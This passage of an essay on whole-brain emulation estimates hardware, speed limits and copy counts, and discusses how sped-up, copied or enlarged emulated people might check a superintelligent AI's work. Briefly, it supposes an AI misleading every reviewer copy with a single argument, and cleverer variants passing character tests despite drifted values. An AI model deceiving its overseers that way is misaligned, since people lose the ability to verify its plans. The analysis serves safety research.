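Memory becomes the limit instead, because the chips must store every synapse's state even when the synapse is inactive. The memo gives the total as 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing this much would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. However, the memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000.

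The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of compression. With long-term learning included, the uncompressed model takes 5 petabytes. Storing its numbers in fewer bits reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, which needs nearly 44,000 chips, the top of the range. The lower estimates also assume pruning, in which programmers delete the weakest synapses until the model fits into 2 petabytes or even 1. Those sizes need 25,000 and 12,500 chips, which the memo rounds down. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain simulation. If memories are stored mainly in the connections, an emulation at the low end of the range may have lost part of what made it that particular person.

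Isaak Freeman, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report, put the requirement at 50,000 H100s in April 2026. That many chips hold 4 petabytes, enough for the unpruned model with shorter numbers but not for the uncompressed one. They supply about 3.4 × 10^18 ordinary operations per second, a quarter of what the step-by-step model requires and several times what the event-driven one does. Their matrix rate is higher, about 5 × 10^19, but mostly unusable here. The estimate is therefore plausible for an emulation limited by memory. It isn't strong independent support for the memo, because the memo's figures come largely from the report Freeman helped to write.

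All of these numbers depend on the assumption that five compartments per neuron are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail, and experiments have not yet settled which level is right.

### The time available for each step

The limit on speed comes from the order in which things happen. The state of the brain at one moment depends on its state just before, so the chips cannot work on different moments at once. They have to finish one step and exchange spikes before starting the next. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 100 microseconds. At a speedup of N, therefore, the whole machine has

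100/N microseconds

to complete a step. At human speed it has 100 microseconds, at a speedup of 5 it has 20, and at 100 it has one.

The table shows how long the neurons' arithmetic alone would take, using the memo's figures and the faster 16-bit rate. The last column is the speedup at which this arithmetic would fill the whole step, leaving no time for synapses or communication.

| H100s | Memory | Arithmetic per step | Upper limit on speedup |
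|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 petabytes | 23 microseconds | 4 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 petabytes | 11 microseconds | 9 |
| 40,000 | 3.2 petabytes | 5.7 microseconds | 18 |
| 50,000 | 4 petabytes | 4.6 microseconds | 22 |
| 200,000 | 16 petabytes | 1.1 microseconds | 88 |

The memo assumes 20,000 chips. At a speedup of 5, simulating the neurons takes 11 of the 20 microseconds available, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At a speedup of 10, only 10 microseconds are available, which is too short to simulate the neurons.

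Even 5 times human speed looks slightly optimistic. According to the memo, neurons close to firing need more precision than 16-bit numbers allow, and in 32-bit arithmetic the same step would take about 22 microseconds. Memory traffic may be a tighter limit. If neurons fire once a second, the event-driven model moves about 11 petabytes of synapse data per second of brain time, which pruning and shorter numbers might cut to about 4.4. In theory 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but by the memo's estimate, such scattered requests would achieve only 10–30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes. The machine would then run at between 1.4 and 4 times human speed. Better arrangement of the data could improve on this, but 5 is best read as the machine's upper limit.

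Giving each emulated person more chips could make them think faster, but the same stock of hardware would then run fewer people. Communication also takes up more of each simulation step as chips are added. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer on which a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network. At a speedup of 100, that hop would take up the whole step.

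### What could raise the limit

Simpler neuron models would reduce the arithmetic, but the machine would still have to deliver the spikes. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron used in the fly simulations, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment neuron.

Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, simulated about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, representing a square millimetre of cortex, on four Graphcore chips. These chips split their memory among thousands of small cores, so each core can reach its own data almost immediately. The circuit ran 22.7 times faster than real time at 0.1-millisecond steps, so each step took about 4.4 microseconds. The previous record was 20 times real time, on a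 purpose-built cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips, while a single consumer graphics card had reached just under 4. Researchers in the field hope for 100, largely because learning unfolds over hours or days and is tedious to study at lower speeds.

When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips, the speedup fell to 15.6. Updating the neurons had been the smallest part of the work, so spreading it over more chips saved little time, and the spikes had to travel farther. On-chip memory is fast but holds little data. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need more than two million of these chips, and nobody knows how fast a machine of that size could run.

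Another option is to use longer time steps. A step of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1 would give the machine ten times as long to compute each one. The Fudan University group that simulated 86 billion neurons used 1-millisecond steps. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) compared these with steps a thousand times shorter and found errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one simulated second, and larger errors over longer periods. They judged this acceptable for matching brain scans, but an emulated person who had to remain the same person for years would need smaller errors.

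The best prospect may be to exploit the brain's delays. A real spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so an emulation does not need to deliver it to a distant neuron by the next step. Feng and colleagues' program sends urgent spikes first, then uses spare time to send those due later, bundling small messages on the way. In their model the average delay was about 76 steps, and the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication methods. Engineers might be able to exceed the one-hop limit at a speedup of 100 if they kept neurons with short delays between them on the same chip.

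### How fast whole-brain simulations run today

So far, only simulations of small circuits have run faster than real time. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of these three results. Roughly halving the firing rate from 15 to 7 reduced the computing time by only 18%, so much of that time did not depend on how often neurons fired.

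This was also an easier problem than an emulation, because the neurons were simple, the synapses could not learn and the model had no transmission delays. Simulating each 1-millisecond step still took at least 65 milliseconds. The memo's machine would have 20 microseconds for each of its steps, less than a three-thousandth of that time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an account of the same project, identifies memory and communication as the bottleneck and concludes that no technology then available could run a nearly complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

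Feng and colleagues' more recent simulation has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Fudan's. Its neurons are simple too, and its synapses are fixed. Its largest memory saving comes from drawing the wiring at random from statistical rules, which lets the program discard a synapse and regenerate an identical one when needed. In tests, this cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation could not save memory this way, because a particular person's synapses don't follow such rules and change as the person learns, so the computer would have to store them.

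Simulations with more detailed neurons are much smaller. The largest that Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes is of a mouse cortex. It has almost ten million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain, and it needed Japan's flagship supercomputer, Fugaku.

### Hanson's much faster emulations

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which the typical emulated person thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. He expects the first emulations to run near human speed, as in the memo, but his account differs from the memo's on what happens as the hardware improves.

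Robin Hanson's central assumption is that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he explains that the brain is highly parallel and its signals are slow compared with electronics, so one processor can serve many neurons in turn. A processor that serves half as many neurons can update each one twice as often, so doubling the hardware doubles the speed. Above a million times human speed, cost rises faster than speed, and he guesses that the absolute limit might be a billion times human speed.

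The evidence from existing machines is mixed. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster, close to what Hanson's rule predicts. When they spread a half-size brain over eight times as many nodes, it ran only about 5.7 times faster, because there was no longer enough computation to overlap with the communication between nodes. The rule seems to hold as long as each processor has enough computation to do. Schöfmann and colleagues' small circuit already had too little per chip, and it slowed down on extra chips.

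Hanson's rule also fails at low speeds, as he acknowledges, because even a very slow emulation has to be stored. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, his middle estimate is that memory costs as much as processing at about one ten-billionth of human speed. The memo's figures put that point at a few times human speed. Part of the difference is probably the type of memory, since a very slow mind could be kept in cheap storage, whereas an H100 comes with expensive fast memory. On the memo's figures, an early emulation would need as many chips to run at human speed as to run at the machine's top speed, so there would be little reason to run it slowly except to save electricity or to talk to people.

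The time available for each step is a bigger problem at the higher speeds. At a speedup of 1,000, a machine that simulates the brain in 0.1-millisecond steps has 0.1 microseconds to compute each one, about a tenth of the time LineShine needs for one network hop. At a speedup of a million, it has 0.1 nanoseconds. The Graphcore chips run at 1.85 billion cycles per second, so the machine would have to finish a step for the entire brain in less than a fifth of a clock cycle.

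Hanson has in mind specialised hardware built from much faster circuits. He calculates that an emulation could run a million times faster than a brain if a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits known, and if energy and cooling were cheap enough. Physics doesn't obviously rule this out. At that speedup, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a biological brain would have 10 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel three metres. But his calculation concerns a single neuron, and most of the work on present machines is moving data between neurons. A speedup of 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a mature technology, but it would be a mistake to plan on it for the first emulated people.

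### What extra speed is good for

A faster emulation can do more serial thinking before a deadline. Suppose a government has one week to decide whether to accept a plan drawn up by an AI. An emulated engineer at a speedup of 5 has five subjective weeks to study it, and can sleep for eight subjective hours in 96 minutes of clock time. The same engineer can read the whole plan, so nothing gets lost in handing the work over to a colleague. Hanson expects very fast emulations to be most valuable for this kind of tightly connected task, such as writing all the parts of a large program or managing a big organisation. He also expects speed to help in negotiations, where one party can think through several replies while the other considers the first.

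Speed does nothing for the parts of a project that are not thinking. If a fraction p of the work is thought and the rest is waiting, a speedup of N makes the whole project faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A year-long research project might involve nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow. (Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature.) An emulation that thinks 5 times as fast as a human would finish the project in 4.8 months. At 1,000 times as fast it would take just over three months, and no speedup could bring it below three. Hanson, who is far more optimistic than most about how fast emulations could run, says their speed alone should not increase economic growth much.

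Fast emulated people would also find it awkward to deal with slower people. To someone living a thousand times faster, a one-second pause in conversation would feel like almost 17 minutes. Hanson expects emulated people who often talk to humans to run near human speed. He also calculates that two people running 1,000 times faster than humans would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from farther away would take noticeably long to arrive.

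A fast mind also ages sooner by the calendar. Hanson thinks minds become less flexible with experience, and that after a few subjective centuries emulated people could no longer compete with younger ones. Three hundred years of experience would take 60 calendar years at a speedup of 5, but less than four months at 1,000. Errors in the emulation would also show up sooner. If a faulty learning rule noticeably changed someone's character after ten subjective years, their friends would see the change in under four days at a speedup of 1,000.

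Finally, more time does not guarantee better ideas. A person who finds a proof too long to hold in mind can use the extra time to take notes, split it into parts and check them one by one. But if the proof depends on a concept that the person can't grasp, running the same brain faster may not help them understand it. Speed is therefore more useful for following and checking a superintelligence's work than for producing work of the same quality.

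## What many copies of one person could do

Copying an emulated person would add workers, whereas speeding her up only gives one person more hours before a deadline. Copying is the usual proposal for turning emulations into a collective superintelligence. The world's AI hardware in 2026 has room for only about 2,200 emulations, so for now the idea depends more on how well the copies work together than on their number.

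### Training one person and running many

A child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years (Sotala 2012, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*). An emulated engineer would have to train only once, because every copy would start with all her skills. Each copy would cost only the hardware it ran on. If an emulation filled the memory of 20,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes per chip, and every chip loaded its share at a gigabyte per second, a new copy would be ready in 80 seconds.

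People's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an employer might exploit this. The employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when she was at her best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short task came in, the employer would start a copy from that saved state, let it finish the task and delete it to free the hardware for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy would first study the background. The employer would then save that copy's state and start many copies from it, each to do a different part.

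He expects bigger gains from education, because they would accumulate. Teachers could try different methods on thousands or even millions of copies, test the results, and use the best performer as the template for the next generation.

Copies would be even more useful if they could pool what they had learned. Sotala mentions proposals for merging minds, but merging is much more speculative than copying. After a week apart, two copies would each have many changed synapses, and nobody knows how to combine the changes without garbling both sets of memories. Until someone works out how, a copy can pass on her knowledge only by explaining it or by becoming the template for new copies.

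### Copies that accept deletion

Under Shulman's method, operators would delete more than 50,000 copies a day if all 2,200 places went to copies that lasted an hour. A copy who cared mainly about her own survival would refuse to cooperate or try to escape. Shulman therefore expects the gains to go to what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

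Some people might agree to have their copies deleted and restarted because of their views on personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, is what matters in survival. On similar views, deleting a copy and starting another from a state saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers sometimes do.

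Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. Shulman acknowledges that deleting a copy is not quite the same. The traveller has a successor who remembers stepping into the machine, whereas a deleted copy leaves only other copies who know nothing of her last hour. A copy may also feel differently about deletion than the woman who consented to it that morning, for example if the copy has just had a good idea.

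In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe minds that are psychologically mature but chronologically young, and could live for a long time but usually don't. They leave open whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, but if it is a new person, an employer who uses Shulman's method is killing staff on a huge scale.

The other benefit of superorganisms is trust. Examiners could study one saved emulation exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged temptations and direct inspection of her software. Every copy started from that state would begin with the same loyalties, and deleting copies after a limited time would prevent those loyalties from changing. Shulman suggests that two hostile countries could use joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would report any treaty breach, and operators would then restore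 them to an earlier state so that they took no other secrets home. Governments could sign treaties they currently cannot verify, provided both trusted the computer running the inspectors.

### Sotala's list of advantages

Copying is one item on a longer list. Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds, meaning both uploads and AI, into four groups:

- Hardware: a digital mind can run faster, do more things in parallel and use more memory.
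- Self-improvement: it can adopt better algorithms, add new mental modules and change its own motivation, for example by removing boredom.
- Cooperation: it can copy itself, share skills, communicate better and work with others without conflicts of interest.
- Freedom from human handicaps: it can correct biases that evolution left in human reasoning.

Emulated people would not get all of these automatically. Sotala expects self-improvement to be harder for an upload than for an AI designed to be modified. Sharing skills would be hard too, since somebody would first have to separate a skill from the rest of the brain.

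Copies of one person would plausibly communicate better than different people do. People misunderstand one another partly because they attach different concepts to the same words, and copies would begin with the same concepts. It is less certain that copies would cooperate better. Large groups of self-interested people often fail to provide things that would benefit everyone, because each member hopes the others will do the work. Minds with a common goal would avoid this problem, but copies of a selfish person would each want money for themselves. Sotala allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do today.

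### How many copies present hardware could run

The size of the workforce depends on the number of chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports figures from the research group Epoch AI for July 2026. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The world total is therefore about

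12 million / 0.27 ≈ 44 million H100-equivalents

The table divides this by the hardware needed for one emulation. It also includes OpenAI, which used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other leading developer, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Copies at 20,000 each | Copies at 40,000 to 10,000 each |
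|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute, July 2026 | 44 million | 2,200 | 1,100–4,400 |
| 1% of it | 440,000 | 22 | 11–44 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 87 | 44–174 |

These figures are rough. It is unclear how much unfinished capacity the July total includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, but an emulation is limited mainly by memory, so a chip that counts as two H100s may not hold exactly twice as much of a brain.

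At a speedup of 5, with fresh copies replacing tired ones so that work never stopped, one emulation would work 840 subjective hours a week, as many as 21 people with 40-hour jobs. The world's AI hardware would then provide the equivalent of about 46,000 full-time workers, and 1% of it about 460. These are the sizes of a large company and a small institute, staffed entirely by copies of one very capable person. Neither would be a collective superintelligence in a world of 8 billion people unless the copies cooperated vastly better than colleagues do. By contrast, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier AI agents at once.

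Some older proposals look less feasible at this scale. Running a thousand copies for Shulman's educational experiments would take almost half of the world's AI hardware, and running a million would be impossible. Sotala calculated that a digital mind might spread to 12,000 copies by hacking personal computers, but he assumed that each copy needed only 10^13 operations per second. The hacked computers would together provide 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second, less than half of what one detailed human emulation needs for its neurons alone.

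Total compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that growth continued and each emulation still needed the same amount of hardware, there would be room for about 15,000 copies after two years and a million after six or seven.

### Copied workers and falling wages

Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that copying would transform the labour market. Suppose an emulated accountant can earn $100 an hour and her hardware costs $60 an hour to rent. Anyone who runs another copy of her makes $40 an hour in profit. As more people do so, the extra accountants push wages down and the extra demand for computers pushes rents up, until the two meet at perhaps $70. Each copy then earns just enough to pay for the machine that runs her. In Sotala's summary of the argument, employers would copy the mind willing to work for the lowest wage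 until nobody needed another worker of that type. Hanson imagines many billions of digital minds living in a space the size of a single skyscraper.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages that barely cover an emulation's hardware might be too low to keep a human alive. Shulman also thinks such wages would favour superorganisms. Even a modest productivity advantage would let a group outbid its competitors for computers, and copies who insist on surviving may no longer be able to pay for the hardware they run on.

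This economy is a long way off on present hardware. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour at a speedup of 5. Computing would have to become 40 times cheaper for an emulation to match the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. The first copies would be worth running only when a particular person's judgement was extremely valuable. If the price fell far enough, most copies would individually have little to save or bargain with. Sotala notes that they might still control a lot of wealth as a group, if they could agree to pool it.

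### Tasks that cannot be split

A thousand engineers can't design a bridge in a thousandth of the time one engineer would take. Copies can share only part of the work, just as speed helps only with the part that is thinking. The same formula therefore applies, with the number of copies in place of the speedup. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to predict the benefit of extra processors.

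Suppose an AI has designed a power grid, and one emulated engineer would need ten months to check it. Copies of her could split nine months of that work by checking components separately, but one mind has to spend the remaining month working out how the components fit together. With 22 copies, the check takes 1 + 9/22 ≈ 1.4 months, about seven times faster than one engineer working alone. With 2,200 copies, a hundred times as many, it still takes just over a month, about ten times faster than one engineer.

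Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. In the time that 22 copies need for this grid, 2,200 could check one with a hundred times as many components, if fitting the parts together still took only a month. That assumption is generous because a larger grid would have many more interactions. Copies would therefore be most useful for broad searches and checks that can be split into independent parts. The time needed for a single long chain of reasoning depends on how fast each copy runs. At a speedup of 5, the engineer's final month would take six days.

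### Shared blind spots and growing differences

Copies of one reviewer also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the serious errors in a design. If three equally able people missed errors independently, less than 1% would get past all three. But if three-quarters of the errors she misses are ones she would never notice, a thousand copies of her would still miss 15%. An AI could mislead all the copies with one argument that persuaded her.

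Sotala observes that human organisations already suffer from groupthink, and a committee of copies with the same memories and habits seems likely to suffer more. Nobody has been able to test this. The obvious remedy is to emulate several people who think differently, or to train copies in different subjects before they review the same plan.

The second remedy works because copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. But after ten subjective years, which take two calendar years at a speedup of 5, one copy may strongly disagree with another about what the group is for, and they could become rivals. To prevent this, Shulman proposes restoring copies to the saved state before they change much, but this also erases whatever they have learned.

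The loss hardly matters for short tasks, but it matters a lot if the aim is to keep up with a superintelligence. Following its research might take years of study, and the copy who had done the studying would be the one her colleagues most needed to keep. They could save her, test her loyalties again and make her the new template. But the tests would have to detect subtle changes in the values of someone who had become much more expert than her examiners.

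### Whose parity it would be

If these problems were solved, and a thousand copies of five people could understand and check everything an AI does, those five people would have reached capability parity. Everyone else would depend on those five people's opinion of the AI instead of on the AI itself.

This could still be an improvement. Most passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, and they are safer because somebody can. But those inspectors answer to a public authority that can replace them. Copies of a few people would serve the rest of humanity in the same way only if outsiders could choose, question and dismiss them.

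Economic incentives favour a narrower choice of people to copy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and whoever pays for the copies would probably choose people who are productive, loyal and willing to accept deletion. Shulman recognised the political danger that a ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy from a few saved states and reset the staff before any of them developed doubts. He writes that the same method could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

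Emulating 2,200 different people once each would spread the benefit more widely and reduce shared blind spots. But it would require 2,200 brain scans and lose the main saving from copying, which is that only one person has to be scanned and trained. Even then, only one person in 3.6 million would be emulated. Emulating everyone would take 3.6 million times as much AI hardware as the world had in July 2026. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and emulations used all of it, reaching that level would take about 16 years.

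## Enlarging and redesigning an emulated mind

Speeding up or copying a mind doesn't change how it thinks, so neither is likely to help an engineer with an idea she cannot grasp. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind that was only sped up "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would take more than extra speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

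The comparison with a dog is a little unfair to humans, who can write down half an idea and return to it the next day, or teach each other algebra. These abilities let people understand quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for foraging. A thousand extra years might therefore do much more for a person than for a dog. Still, nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have abilities that humans lack.

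### Whether people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that humans and AI could in principle understand all the same things. He starts from the universality of computation. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. Deutsch regards the brain as such a computer. If so, its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people could speed up their own thinking with whatever technology made an AI faster.

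Some people suspect that understanding certain concepts requires special hardware, so an alien that had it might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that this hardware could only be another computer, so engineers could build a device that computes the same signals and connect it to a brain that lacks it.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could invent quantum computing if they chose to. Deutsch thinks they could learn it, because the main things holding them back are their existing ideas and interests, which he calls software. Patel then pointed out that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of the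 twins might lead both families to treat them alike. This is possible, but inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raise two further objections. The first is that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and a brain does not, so limiting the size of a person's ideas may also limit which ideas they can have. The second is that computing something differs from understanding it. One commenter says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it or how it related to anything else.

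Deutsch may be right in principle, but most of the difficulty lies in providing "enough time and memory". An emulation might occupy petabytes of computer memory, yet the emulated person could hold no more in mind than before, because those petabytes only store her synapses. Somebody would have to connect any extra memory to her thinking. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human intellect, but only after intricate changes to its neurons. His argument is therefore a reason to think enlargement could work, but it doesn't make enlargement unnecessary.

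### Adding neurons and working memory

The most obvious way to enlarge an emulation is to give it more neurons. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory, letting someone follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. The human correlation is modest, though. Patel put the correlation between skull size and IQ at about 0.3, which would account for only 9% of the variation in IQ.

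Long-range connections may matter more than the number of neurons. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. Programmers could add millions of new fibres to an emulation by editing a file, which surgeons could hardly do in living tissue.

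The hardware needed to enlarge an emulation depends on how its neurons are connected. If an emulation needs 20,000 H100s, doubling its neurons would raise that to about 40,000, provided each neuron kept the same number of synapses. If each neuron instead connected to the same fraction of the other neurons as before, the number of synapses would quadruple and the emulation would need about 80,000 H100s.

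A harder problem is that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are unusually sociable and talkative but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to a frontal cortex of normal size in an otherwise shrunken brain, so that its signals dominate. Others think people with the syndrome get more practice at the skills they have. If Deacon is right, enlarging only the frontal cortex of a healthy brain might cause similar trouble.

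Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, a useful test for proposed improvements. If evolution could easily have made a change that increased intelligence, and did not, the change probably has a drawback. Adding neurons does fairly well on this test. Neurons use energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but neither constraint matters for software. Raising the level of some brain chemical does worse, since evolution could easily have done that.

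To add neurons usefully, engineers would need to know how brain regions share work and how new cells integrate with existing ones. An adult brain is past some of the periods when it learns most readily. Reopening those periods might let the new tissue learn, but might also disturb old memories. Testers could measure a larger working memory in minutes, and a seizure would be obvious, but a slowly developing psychosis would be much harder to catch. The best safeguard would be to run an unenlarged copy alongside the enlarged one for subjective years and compare them.

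### Linking the mind to tools and other minds

An emulated person could also have a calculator built into her mind. When she decided to multiply two numbers, the program would send them to an ordinary processor and return the answer as a thought. Engineers would need software that could recognise the intention to multiply in her neural activity, translate the numbers into digital form and write the result back in a form her neurons could use. Multiplication is probably one of the easier cases. Benson-Tilsen says nobody knows what the computer's part of the system should do for creative or philosophical work.

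He is more hopeful about connecting brains to each other, because neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons. In living people, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. An emulation avoids that problem, and copies of one person would at least begin with matching brains. But two people who share thoughts could also share a delusion, or gradually lose track of whose intentions were whose.

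Testers could easily mistake a person with a clever tool for a cleverer person. Shulman warns in his comment on *We have to upgrade* that a cyborg would soon be mostly AI, and his warning applies here too. Testers could disconnect the tool and ask the person to explain, in her own words, the conclusion she had just reached. If she could only repeat it, she would have relied on the tool to understand it.

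### Editing learning, attention and motivation

Engineers can improve software most when they understand how it works. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. If researchers understood the brain's algorithms equally well, redesigning them might improve an emulation far more than adding chips would.

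Sotala describes several possible edits. An emulated person might copy the effects of a drug without taking it, or remove the neural effects of fatigue and boredom. A more ambitious edit might add a new mental module, such as a "codic cortex" that perceived the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives a blue object under yellow light. Designers would need to know which receptors a drug acts on to copy its effects, but they would need something close to a theory of perception to build a codic cortex.

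Edits to motivation are dangerous because they can remove the wish to reverse them. In Sotala's example, an upload distressed that her friends are dying gives herself the delusion that they are always alive, and she would then see nothing to repair. Subtler edits, such as removing boredom, could also do harm. Boredom is sometimes a sign that an approach is going nowhere, and a researcher who never felt it might spend a subjective decade on a bad idea.

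The edited person's own report is therefore poor evidence, and testers would have to compare her judgements with outside facts and with those of an unedited copy. The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation argues that such checks would probably not be enough. Small biochemical changes alter personality, and making someone much cleverer is a far larger intervention. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose designers chose its structure.

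### Selecting among random variants

Evolution improved brains without understanding them, and people could try the same with emulations by making copies with random changes, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. This method needs less knowledge of the brain than any other way to enlarge a mind. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread on whether emulations would soon become obsolete, includes the suggestion that engineers could run tens of thousands or even billions of such experiments very cheaply.

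Testing many variants of an emulated mind would be slow on present hardware. If each variant needs one subjective year of testing, each test would take 73 days at a speedup of 5. With 1% of the world's AI compute, enough to run 22 emulations at once, testing a generation of 1,000 variants would take about nine years. Using all of the world's AI compute would cut this to 73 days.

The greater worry is that the survivors' values would drift. Testers can select only for what they can measure. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), an essay on the risks of enhancing human intelligence, Benson-Tilsen concedes that increasing only the easily measured traits could distort the others. Kindness is harder to test than problem-solving, and a cleverer variant would be better at passing tests of character. Small risks also add up. If each generation had a 2% chance of an unnoticed change for the worse, the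 chance of at least one in 50 generations would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is more prone to this problem than other kinds of enhancement, even before anyone starts selecting. The structures beneath the cortex do much to shape what people value, but their physiology varies more, so they are harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work.

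Supporters of selection hope that drift would be temporary. At some point a variant might become clever enough to improve herself deliberately without changing what she cares about, but it is unclear whether her values would survive until then. Longer generations would give each improved group time to redesign the next round of tests. Alternatively, the group could stop once its members were only slightly cleverer than ordinary people and use their ability to design a safe AI. Both plans require everyone with the technology to show restraint, and the people involved might not be the most cautious. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so the method would create many damaged people, and someone willing to do that to her own copies may be a poor choice of person to emulate.

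*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic because people can observe their own minds, so greater intelligence and better introspection might let them steer their values deliberately. But a person whose values have changed judges the change by her new values. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations*, a post that welcomes such a world, suspects that this explains most of people's approval of how they have changed, and that their past selves would often have objected. Developers could save the original emulation and ask her whether she approves of the changes. She would be a good judge of whether her successor had become cruel, but a poor judge of a moral argument she couldn't follow.

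### Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation

In distillation, programmers train a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. Distilling an emulation might let it run on much less hardware, freeing the rest for more copies or further enlargement, but it would not by itself make the emulated person cleverer.

Redesigning an emulation might greatly reduce the computation it needs. The memo estimates that an efficient emulation would need 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10^15 might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, which is roughly the peak rate of a single H100 on matrix multiplication. However, matching a brain's cognitive work is different from reproducing a particular person. Storing even one bit for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 21 terabytes, the fast memory of about 270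 H100s. To fit on one chip, a network would have to exploit a great deal of redundancy in the person's brain or leave out some of what she knew.

If the brain divides neatly into regions, programmers could record every spike entering and leaving each one and train a network to replace it. They would need to know where to draw the boundaries, but not how each region works. Training only on outward behaviour would give them far less information from each hour of running the emulation.

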